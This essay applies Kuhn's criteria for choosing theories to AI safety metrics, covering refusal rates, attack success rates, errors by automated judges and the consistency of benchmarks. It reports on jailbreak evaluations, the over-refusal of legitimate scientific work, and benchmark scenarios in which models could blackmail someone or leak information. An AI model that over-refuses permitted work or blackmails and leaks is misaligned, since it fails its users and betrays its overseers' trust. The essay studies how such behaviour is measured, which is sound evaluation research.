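# Choosing metrics for AI safety: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness, and the influence of other interests

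## What a safety metric is, and Kuhn's five criteria

A safety metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a number or grade, which people take to show how safe the system is. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, and increasingly write code and operate other software. Developers publish safety numbers when they release a model, outside evaluators publish others, and regulators and customers have to interpret both. Two very common metrics are the refusal rate, which is the share of requests a model declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved. Many other numbers come from benchmarks, which each combine a fixed set of test items with a metric for scoring them.

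Different metrics often rank the same systems differently. A company that reports the metric favourable to it has not necessarily made a false statement, and a regulator who prefers another metric needs a reason. Scientists have long faced a similar problem in choosing between rival theories. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known list of what they look for: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Whether this list for theories also suits metrics depends on what a metric consists of, which is much more than the final number.

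### The parts of a metric

Even a metric that sounds as simple as a refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines, requires six choices before anyone can act on it: the construct (the property the number should measure), a precise definition of it, the test items, the judge who classifies each response, the method for combining those classifications into a score, and the threshold for acting on the score.

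For example, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Because the prompts were identical, the spread reflects real differences between the models or the services that deliver them, but it is much less clear whether it reflects differences in safety.

The construct reflects the needs of a particular user. The five authors work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and have in mind a biologist who wants a model to run an automated design pipeline in which one refusal halts everything. That user would see a refusal of legitimate work as a fault, but a developer worried about biological weapons could find the same high percentage reassuring. Another benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), has a different construct, which is whether a model declines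 a question that the documents it was given cannot answer. In that benchmark, a missing refusal is a sign of overconfidence and is unrelated to misuse.

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the rate of harmful successes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that DrugAgent, an AI agent for scientific work, refused an average of 8.7% of explicitly harmful requests, with an attack success rate of 1.3%. About nine in ten requests therefore ended in neither an explicit refusal nor a harmful success. DrugAgent looks reckless if judged only by its refusal rate and very safe if judged only by its attack success rate.

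A chosen construct still needs a definition. Wallach and colleagues, whose scheme *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) relays, distinguish a background concept, which covers the various things people with different purposes mean by a word, from a systematised concept, which is one clear definition fixed for a given purpose. An instrument and its measurements can be checked only against the systematised concept. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers one such definition for refusal, labelling every response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is then the share of *harmless* prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of *toxic* prompts that draw unsafe content. Even so, judges could disagree over whether a response that opens with a safety warning and then helps is a refusal or safe compliance. Weidener and colleagues found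 a pattern of hedging and then helping in nine of 18 frontier models on their riskiest prompts, and a metric with only the labels "refused" and "complied" cannot record it.

The test items tie the result to a particular population of cases, a limitation that *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) treats as inherent in benchmarks. Weidener and colleagues wrote their prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same design task with a different target protein: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen (the "borderline" tier), or one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls (the "dual-use" tier). A difference in refusals within a set is therefore very unlikely to come from the wording of the task. But the tier depends only on the target, so a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin counts as dual-use, even though such a protein might be the start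 of an antidote.

Models also see each test item in a context, which in the main test was a short standing instruction to act as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. When the researchers tried four other instructions on a subset of 36 prompts and five models, the refusal rates of Anthropic's models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other models by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. The order of the providers stayed the same, but for some models the refusal rate clearly depended on the instruction as well as the model.

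A person or a program then has to label the responses. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a method that needs little computation. It compares the opening of each response with a dictionary of stock refusals and counts a refusal whenever a similarity score exceeds 0.6, so a response that begins with an apology and continues with complete instructions would count as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues instead used three language models as judges, from companies with no model in the main test, and took the majority label. If all three disagreed, they used the most restrictive label, which raises the refusal rate. Some evidence suggests that refusals are easier to judge than unsafe compliance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, compared two automatic judges with human labels on 185 responses, and both judges agreed with the humans more closely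 about refusals. This may partly explain why refusal rates are so common, but it is little reason to think they measure the right thing.

Aggregation comes next, and here quite ordinary arithmetic can reverse a ranking. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half the prompts in a test are harmless and half are dangerous. Model A refuses 60% of the dangerous ones and none of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 30% of each. Both have an overall refusal rate of 30%. Youden's *J*, a standard statistic for how well a test tells two groups apart, subtracts the share of harmless requests refused from the share of dangerous requests refused:

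*J* = (refusal rate on dangerous prompts) − (refusal rate on harmless prompts)

Model A scores 0.6 and model B scores 0. A model that refuses everything or one that refuses nothing also scores 0. In the test by Weidener and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. They conclude that refusal rate misranks models, which seems right for their purpose. But *J* still depends on every earlier decision, including the rule that classified the toxin-binding protein as dangerous.

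Some less visible choices concern what to add together and what to leave out. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), total refusal is the sum of refusals by the model and blocks by the provider, the company that serves the model and may run its own filters. Someone who obtained the model without those filters would face only the model's own refusals. The researchers also compute their pass rate only over runs that returned a valid decision, which excludes refused runs. This is a reasonable way to measure how well the model does when it attempts a task, but a model that refused nine tasks out of ten and got the tenth right would have a pass rate of 100%.

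The threshold comes last. A developer might hold back any model that refuses fewer than 95% of a list of dangerous requests, but would need some reason beyond the list and the labels to choose 95% rather than 90% or 99.9%. Weidener and colleagues had to set a threshold for a smaller decision, which was when to mark items for human review. They did so when agreement among the judges fell below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, while acknowledging that the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The right threshold depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which philosophers discuss under the name "inductive risk".

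### Kuhn's argument

None of these choices is arbitrary, but two competent people could make most of them differently. Kuhn thought the same of choices between scientific theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that proof alone cannot settle whether a new theory should replace an established one, and critics took him to mean that scientists settle it by mob psychology. Kuhn replied by setting out the reasons that scientists share in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1974), an essay best known from his 1977 book *The Essential Tension*.

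Kuhn wrote that a good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences within its domain agree with existing experiments and observations, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories about related parts of nature. It has broad scope, with consequences that extend far beyond the observations it was originally meant to explain. It is simple in the sense that it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused, which is a stricter requirement than being short or easy. It is also fruitful, revealing new phenomena or previously unnoticed relationships among known ones. Kuhn did not claim that the list was complete, and others have added to it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that AI safety research needs stricter standards of evidence than mainstream AI research uses,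 because safety researchers must bound the worst outcomes and cannot rely on good average performance.

Kuhn thought that each criterion is imprecise, so people can legitimately disagree about how it applies to a case, and that the criteria conflict with one another. His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the earth rests at the centre, and Copernicus's, in which the earth moves around the sun.

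Accuracy did not decide between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's, because Copernicus's predicted the positions of the planets no better until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn observes that nobody would have made those improvements if nobody had found other reasons to take up the system. Consistency favoured Ptolemy. Both systems were internally consistent, but a moving earth contradicted the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in only one sense. Computing where Mars would be on a given night took about as much work under either system. But to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion, such as the way planets periodically appear to reverse course, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared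 about this kind of simplicity, but working astronomers had no particular reason to, since their job was to compute positions.

Two rival theories can also each be more accurate than the other about different things. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of success mattered more, and none of Kuhn's five criteria determines that.

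So the criteria function, in Kuhn's phrase, "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". In *Disagreement and Values in Science*, Ward distinguishes three kinds of disagreement that result. Scientists differ over which criteria belong on the list, how much weight each deserves, and what each means in a concrete case. To suggest that these differences are real, she cites a survey by the philosopher Samuel Schindler, in which 48% of natural scientists agreed that a theory may not conflict with *any* of the relevant data and 44% disagreed. Schindler read his survey as evidence against Kuhn, since natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers ranked the criteria in much the same order on average. Ward replies, surely correctly, that group averages cannot show whether the individuals in a group agree.

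In the chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to the word "values" because it makes the criteria sound freely chosen, as if two people could hold opposite ones and neither be mistaken. This worry has some force for safety metrics, since a developer could disregard accuracy if it were a matter of taste. But Kuhn's argument requires only that people who all care about accuracy can still disagree about which observations it is most important for a theory or metric to get right.

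Kuhn thought the disagreement among scientists was useful. If every scientist applied the same algorithm, they would all switch theories at once, and nobody would do the early work that shows whether a new theory is promising. The argument also applies well to researchers developing metrics, but it is less useful to a regulator who must approve or refuse a single model and can't spread the risk across several choices.

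### Epistemic and other values

McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, accepted Kuhn's argument that choosing a theory takes judgment, and distinguished two kinds of values that might guide it. Epistemic values are those we have reason to think will help inquiry towards truth or reliable knowledge. He called everything else that might sway a choice, whether political, moral, social or religious, "non-epistemic". A value counts as non-epistemic in a given context if there is no sufficient case that imposing it will improve the fit between theory and world.

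The words "in that context" matter because the same feature can count as epistemic in one context and not in another. Suppose an evaluator prefers one way of counting refusals. The reason is epistemic if the method agrees better with biologists' labels, and pragmatic if the method costs less. McMullin thought pragmatic reasons of this kind were unavoidable because time and money are finite. The reason is moral if the evaluator thinks a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm, and commercial if a company prefers the method because its own product comes out on top. All four reasons could lead to the same metric, and readers could not tell from the score which one was behind the choice.

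McMullin expected science to filter out non-epistemic influences in the long run, as other researchers repeat experiments and test a theory's weak points. A decision to release an AI system may come well before this happens.

### Whether criteria for theories apply to an instrument

There is an obvious objection to all this. A theory makes claims about the world, whereas a metric is an instrument, and a thermometer is neither true nor false. Why should it answer to criteria for theories? *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) goes further and doubts that the criteria fit AI research in general. After restating Kuhn's list, it argues that most such research does not produce theories meant to predict across diverse settings, so that it makes little sense to judge the work along these dimensions. (Its remedy is to change the research.)

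Some of Kuhn's criteria apply readily to instruments. McMullin counts accuracy in a measurement and reproducibility in an experiment among the epistemic values. Boge points out in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* that measurement specialists already distinguish accuracy, which on one reading is how close a measurement is to the true value, from precision, which is how little repeated measurements vary. These resemble Kuhn's accuracy and consistency. Applying scope, simplicity and fruitfulness to instruments needs more of an argument.

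The most useful one comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker's view of scientific models, called adequacy for purpose. Modellers know from the outset that their models, such as a scale model of San Francisco Bay, are false in some respects. Parker therefore asks whether people can use a model to do the job, rather than whether it is true. A model is adequate for a purpose if and only if a specified type of use is very likely to achieve that purpose. The type of use covers who the users are, what method they follow, the circumstances, and how faithfully the model represents its target. Other philosophers have since extended the view to measuring instruments.

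On this account, the statement that a metric is adequate for a given purpose is true or false, though the metric itself is neither, and people can collect evidence about that statement. "The refusal rate on harmless prompts is adequate for choosing a model to run a protein-design pipeline" may well be true. The DrugAgent case is a reason to doubt that "the overall refusal rate is adequate for deciding whether a model would help someone make a weapon." Such statements can be false because the metric falls short on one of Kuhn's criteria. A score that holds only for the prompts in the test lacks the scope that a release decision needs. A score so intricate that its users misread it is inadequate for those users, even if a statistician could use it correctly.

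How much of each criterion is enough also depends on the purpose. Modellers who helped the Dutch government compare ways of adapting the Rhine delta to climate change chose a fast model and tolerated some inaccuracy, provided it was too small to affect the decisions. The opposite trade can also be sensible. In Boge's example, biologists accept that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is complex and does only one thing, because its predictions are accurate. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) relays a proposal by the philosopher Heather Douglas that would limit such trades. She treats internal consistency and agreement with the evidence as minimal criteria for any theory, and simplicity and scope as merely desirable. A similar limit seems plausible for metrics. A narrow and complicated measure of one grave risk may be well worth having, but not if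 it contradicts itself or has no connection with the risk.

However, judging a metric by its adequacy for purpose leaves open which purposes are good. A refusal rate that a company designed to reassure its customers could be perfectly adequate for that purpose. Anyone who defends a metric in this way therefore has to state the purpose openly, and for a *safety* metric the purpose has to include finding out something true about how the system behaves. Under that condition, a reader can ask how well any metric meets each of Kuhn's criteria.

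| Criterion | What Kuhn asked of a theory | What to ask of a safety metric |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do its consequences agree with experiment and observation? | Does the score match the property that people use it to measure? |
| Consistency | Does it avoid contradicting itself and other accepted theories? | Does the metric give the same verdict when someone repeats the test, and does that verdict fit the other evidence? |
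| Scope | Do its consequences reach beyond what it originally had to explain? | For which risks, users and conditions does the score still hold, beyond the items in the test? |
| Simplicity | Does it bring order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected? | Does the score put many observations into a form its users can grasp, without hiding differences that bear on their decision? |
| Fruitfulness | Does it disclose new phenomena or unnoticed relationships? | Does working with the metric lead people to failures they did not know about, or to safer systems? |

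## Accuracy: whether the score matches what it is meant to measure

The attack success rate is a good test case for accuracy, the first of Kuhn's criteria, because it looks like a simple count of the harmful goals that a judge marks as achieved. Researchers cite it as evidence that one system is safer or one attack method more effective than another.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all six of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the evidence often supports neither conclusion. They start with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better also assumes that other patients would respond similarly, and that three-year survival is the right measure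 of "better", regardless of side effects or price.

An attack success rate of 0.65 is likewise only an estimate. The quantity it estimates, the estimand, is the probability of success across a population of harmful goals, given a definition of success and conditions such as how many attempts the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the estimands are comparable. Comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, "measurement validity", is that each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Testing more goals narrows the margin of error but does not fix a failure of either condition.

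### One success in 392 attempts

"Attack success rate" is usually the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, and a tester may allow one attempt at each goal or several hundred. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures were calculated differently. For the established method, Huang's team passed one response per goal to the judge. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per goal (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a second model to pick the most promising one for the judge. So the 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one response in 392 does.

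The difference this makes is easy to calculate. Suppose that each response to some request has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that one response is harmless is 0.99, and the chance that all 392 are harmless is 0.99 multiplied by itself 392 times, which is about 0.02. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 ≈ 0.98

Over 392 attempts, a model that gives in to an attack one time in a hundred would almost always count as defeated, and one that gives in one time in a thousand would count as defeated about 32% of the time. Huang's method may still be the better one, but the scores of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show that it is. A fairer comparison would allow both methods 392 attempts.

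Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under nearly all the settings. The share of requests with at least one success varied much more, because some settings spread a small chance of success over many more requests. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while another has a one-in-five chance of complying with each request. Both have a single-response success rate of 0.2, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses is 0.2 for the first model and almost 1 for the second.

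Neither way of counting is more accurate in general. The "at least one" rate describes someone who can retry all night, while the single-response rate is closer for someone whose account the provider closes after a few attempts. Comparing one kind of rate with the other is an error, and it can make a whole field of attack methods look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts per goal, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 0.83, close to the 0.88 that the best of the 17 methods had scored. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent effectiveness could well come from the extra attempts.

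Readers often cannot check for this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the rate are frequently ambiguous, and that the code released with a study often omits the calculation. Unless the testers kept the individual responses, nobody can later recompute the rates on a common basis.

### "Harmful" prompts that broke no policy

Two rates can be meant to measure comparable quantities and still measure them badly, and the test items may be one cause. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of use that companies such as OpenAI and Google restrict. Even without any attack, the systems they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and in some categories with 80% or more. Either the systems were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful.

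The second explanation looks right. One adult content prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a helpful answer to either would not break any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly permitted for two. Several of the ten began with "Can you", so a model could answer yes without producing any campaign material. In the example responses that Chu's team published, Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy.

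Chu and colleagues reported as a striking result that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibits such uses. A high score on these prompts partly reflects willingness to answer permitted questions, so a model that refused to discuss dating apps at all would have looked safer.

An identical procedure, such as giving every system the same prompts, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test items, the test no longer measures what it did before. Conversely, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French.

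### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss harmful responses, and it can flag harmless ones. Let *a* be the true rate, which is the share of a system's responses that really are harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Harmful responses make up a fraction *a* of the total and contribute TPR × *a* to the score. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − *a* and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

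expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The score is right for every value of *a* only if the judge never errs. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Suppose the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones for system A, and 90% and 30% for system B.

System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

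System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge handles its responses differently. A report that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems would be true, but it would not warn readers of this difference.

The formula also limits how far a judge's errors can distort a comparison. When two systems have the same true rate, the gap between their scores is a weighted average of the gaps in TPR and FPR, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. In the example, both gaps are 0.14, and so is the gap in scores. A tester who knew that the judge's error rates differed by at most 0.14 between systems could still trust the direction of a 0.40 gap in scores, apart from sampling error. If the error rates are the same for both systems, the gap in scores is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is Youden's *J* applied to the judge. A judge that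 does better than chance therefore shrinks the true gap but keeps the systems in the right order.

There is evidence that judges' error rates differ between systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance, but rarely did so with other models. They also used two judges to score an attack on two later Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. At least one judge must be badly wrong about at least one model, and the scores alone are not enough to identify which.

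If a tester knows the judge's error rates, however, the formula can run backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that amounts to

*a* = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

and proposes estimating the error rates from a set of responses with known labels. With the right error rates for each system, the scores of 0.46 and 0.60 both become 0.5, as they should. But labels cost money, and a tester might be tempted to measure the judge's errors on system A and use them for both. System B's corrected rate would then be (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or about 0.73. The false gap between the systems would have grown from 0.14 to 0.23.

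*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result with real data. Two models answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, and Gemma 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points according to the answer key. The raw verdicts of a judge model put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the result was uncertain by more than 50 points in either direction. A different statistical method, also with separate labels for each model, got the order right but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 15 points. The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases. The exam was not a safety test, but its answer key made the reversal visible,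 and most safety tests don't have one.

Researchers usually use human labels as a substitute for the true answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under several kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the attacker simply asked for the harmful content, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from one model and 58% of those from another.

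These figures understate how well judges do overall, because the sample leaves out every response that the first judge passed as safe, and most of those were probably plain refusals. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and images, reports a much better result from a broader sample. The majority verdict of five judge models matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses. Of the 39 disagreements about harm, the researchers attributed 24 to borderline severity and ten to cultural context, leaving five clear errors by the judges. The two findings are compatible because judges can be reliable on ordinary responses but poor on the odd, half-compliant ones that attacks tend to produce. An attack success rate depends heavily on those half-compliant responses. The type of harm may matter too, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across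 Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judge models generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence.

False positives distort a metric most when it requires only one success among many attempts. Suppose a system never produces anything harmful, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If the errors are again independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 responses is 98%, so a perfectly safe system would appear almost completely unsafe. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack method that relies on very many attempts had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that humans had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting the goal as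 achieved.

### Calibrating without a true value

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but the labels depend on how the labellers define harm. In that study, they counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. Another team might count only responses that would really help a criminal. The judge's verdicts would stay the same, but its false positive rate and the true rate *a* would change.

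Chouldechova and colleagues represent that decision as an "oracle", an ideal criterion that sorts every response correctly, but they accept that testers generally can't access it directly. A written policy helps, because experts can judge whether a response breaks it. But when Chouldechova and colleagues applied OpenAI's policy themselves, they found seven prompts out of ten borderline. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that rating tasks about toxic language or threats to physical safety often have more than one correct answer, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. A majority vote still produces a single label, which doesn't show whether the minority made a mistake or interpreted the instructions differently.

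Even temperature, which seems to have a true value for a thermometer to match, can be known only through instruments. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) notes that thermometers can work by thermal expansion, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, and that people treat them as measuring the same quantity to the extent that their readings agree, allowing for calibration and noise. She imagines two thermometers that rely on machine learning and pass the usual accuracy tests, yet disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. This disagreement would undermine the claim that either one reliably measures temperature. Physics therefore has an advantage over safety testing because its very different instruments give readings that converge. How far safety benchmarks converge is a question of consistency.

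Even if judges agreed, the score might not measure safety, because they might all be applying the same bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply this definition without error, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

### Validity as an argument

Psychologists developed validity theory to justify test scores for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts one version of it to machine learning. In this version, validity, like adequacy for purpose, belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, which the person drawing the conclusion must state and defend.

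In this procedure, researchers state exactly what they want to infer from the score, list the conditions under which the inference would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They may need to repeat these steps. To make the process manageable, Freiesleben and Zezulka divide ambitious inferences into smaller ones with standard conditions. They developed the scheme for benchmarks that test prediction, such as image labelling, but four of their five smaller inferences also apply naturally to an attack success rate.

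| Inference | What someone concludes from the rate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The rate would be about the same on new prompts of the same kind. | The developer did not tune the system on the test prompts, and the prompts are a large enough random sample. |
| Extrapolation | Other tests of the same risk would give a similar result. | The result survives a change of prompts, judge and scoring method. |
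| Conceptualisation | The rate reflects resistance to misuse. | The prompts ask for things that are really harmful and cover the main kinds of misuse, and the judge's idea of success fits the construct. |
| Decision | A developer should release any system whose rate is below some limit. | The limit reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects. |

Each inference relies on the ones above it, so the whole argument fails if any one of them does. The dating-app prompts undermine conceptualisation, however many a tester uses. The reversal between the two Claude models undermines extrapolation. Choosing a limit also involves judgments about harm, which measurement cannot supply.

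The fourth step, cutting the inference back, is where the approach is most useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark on which models label photographs. Researchers long treated it as a measure of progress in computer vision. When another team rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up across several other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be wrong on other data. The rankings held up even though about a fifth of ImageNet's images could plausibly take more than one label, so a benchmark can be useful even if its correct answers are somewhat ambiguous.

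Safety rankings may not be as robust. In one of the cases above, the judge reversed the order of two models, and in another, correcting for false positives moved an attack method from first place to last. Safety testers can learn from the example to fall back on a narrower claim that the evidence supports. Huang's figures, for instance, support the claim that, according to one judge, one method achieved 89% of its goals with 392 responses to choose from and another achieved 31% with a single response, but they don't show which method is more effective.

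Validity theory has no formula for how much evidence is enough, and a determined company could write a long but unconvincing validity argument. But the theory requires a score's critics and defenders to say which assumption they disagree about. It also requires more as the construct becomes more abstract. For a property that nobody can observe directly, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory of what the property is and how it affects behaviour. A score for resistance to misuse may need only a good definition of misuse, but a score for honesty would need an account of what it means for a language model to be honest, and researchers have not agreed on one.

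Some safety testing doesn't have to meet most of these requirements. Chouldechova and colleagues say that their argument does not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because such work doesn't need to estimate a failure rate. If an expert confirms that one response contains working instructions for something dangerous, the system can produce such instructions, regardless of how many attempts the testers made or how unreliable the judge was that first flagged the response. A developer can start fixing the fault without knowing how often it occurs or whether a rival's system has it too.

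## Consistency: whether a metric agrees with itself and with other metrics

Kuhn wanted a theory to be consistent both with itself and with other accepted theories. Similarly, a safety metric should give about the same result when someone repeats the test, agree with other measures of the same construct, and produce results that fit what people already know about the systems. A metric can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. The "hibiscus" rule, for instance, would give repeatable results, but we have no reason to expect its scores to agree with any other measure of safety.

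### Repeating the test

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Running the whole test several times directly checks for this variation, but it costs money and testers seldom do it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act by using software tools. Only a few of the 40 report how much scores vary between runs.

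A cheaper check is to divide the test items at random into two halves, score every model on each half, and see how closely the two sets of scores agree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its 44 tasks gave an average correlation between halves of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A full test has twice as many items as a half and is therefore steadier, so statisticians apply a standard correction:

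*r* (full test) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.86 / 1.93 ≈ 0.96

AgentHarm's ranking depends very little on which tasks are in the test. A set of fictional scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information, was less consistent. Its blackmail and leaking halves correlated at 0.54, or 0.70 after the correction. But Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so we can't tell from these figures what a second run would have given.

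Another team can also repeat a test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, had three models and 14 benchmarks in common with HELM, an older large-scale evaluation project, and compared the rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical orders. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, when there are no ties,

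*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

On ten of the benchmarks the average *ρ* was 0.74, and on the other four it was 0.25. These averages are crude, because with only three models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers *ρ* from 1 to 0.5. Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks because the rankings disagreed, so some of the agreement on the remaining ten comes from the selection.

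The four failures arose because HELM showed each model some worked examples before the question, while Desai's team gave only an instruction. Answers in the wrong form then scored zero even if they were correct. On one benchmark, Llama 2 70B produced no scorable response to any item. Two careful teams can therefore get different rankings from the same items because of a prompting detail that neither would consider part of the metric.

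### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test measures of properties that nobody can observe directly. Measures of the same property should agree even when they use different methods (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should rank people in much the same order as a clinician's interviews about anxiety, but not in the same order as a vocabulary test.

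Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring every property by every method and putting all the correlations in a grid. The grid can reveal a fault that a single comparison would miss. If scores on an anxiety questionnaire correlate more closely with scores on an ambition questionnaire than with the results of interviews about anxiety, they probably reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than how anxious they are.

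This design is hard to apply to AI benchmarks. Psychologists would normally compare a new test with an already validated one, but hardly any AI benchmarks have been validated. Developers also describe what their benchmarks measure in vague terms, so two benchmarks described as measuring "bias" may measure different things. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. They read the developers' descriptions of each benchmark's purpose, gave benchmarks with similar purposes the same label, and tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models alike.

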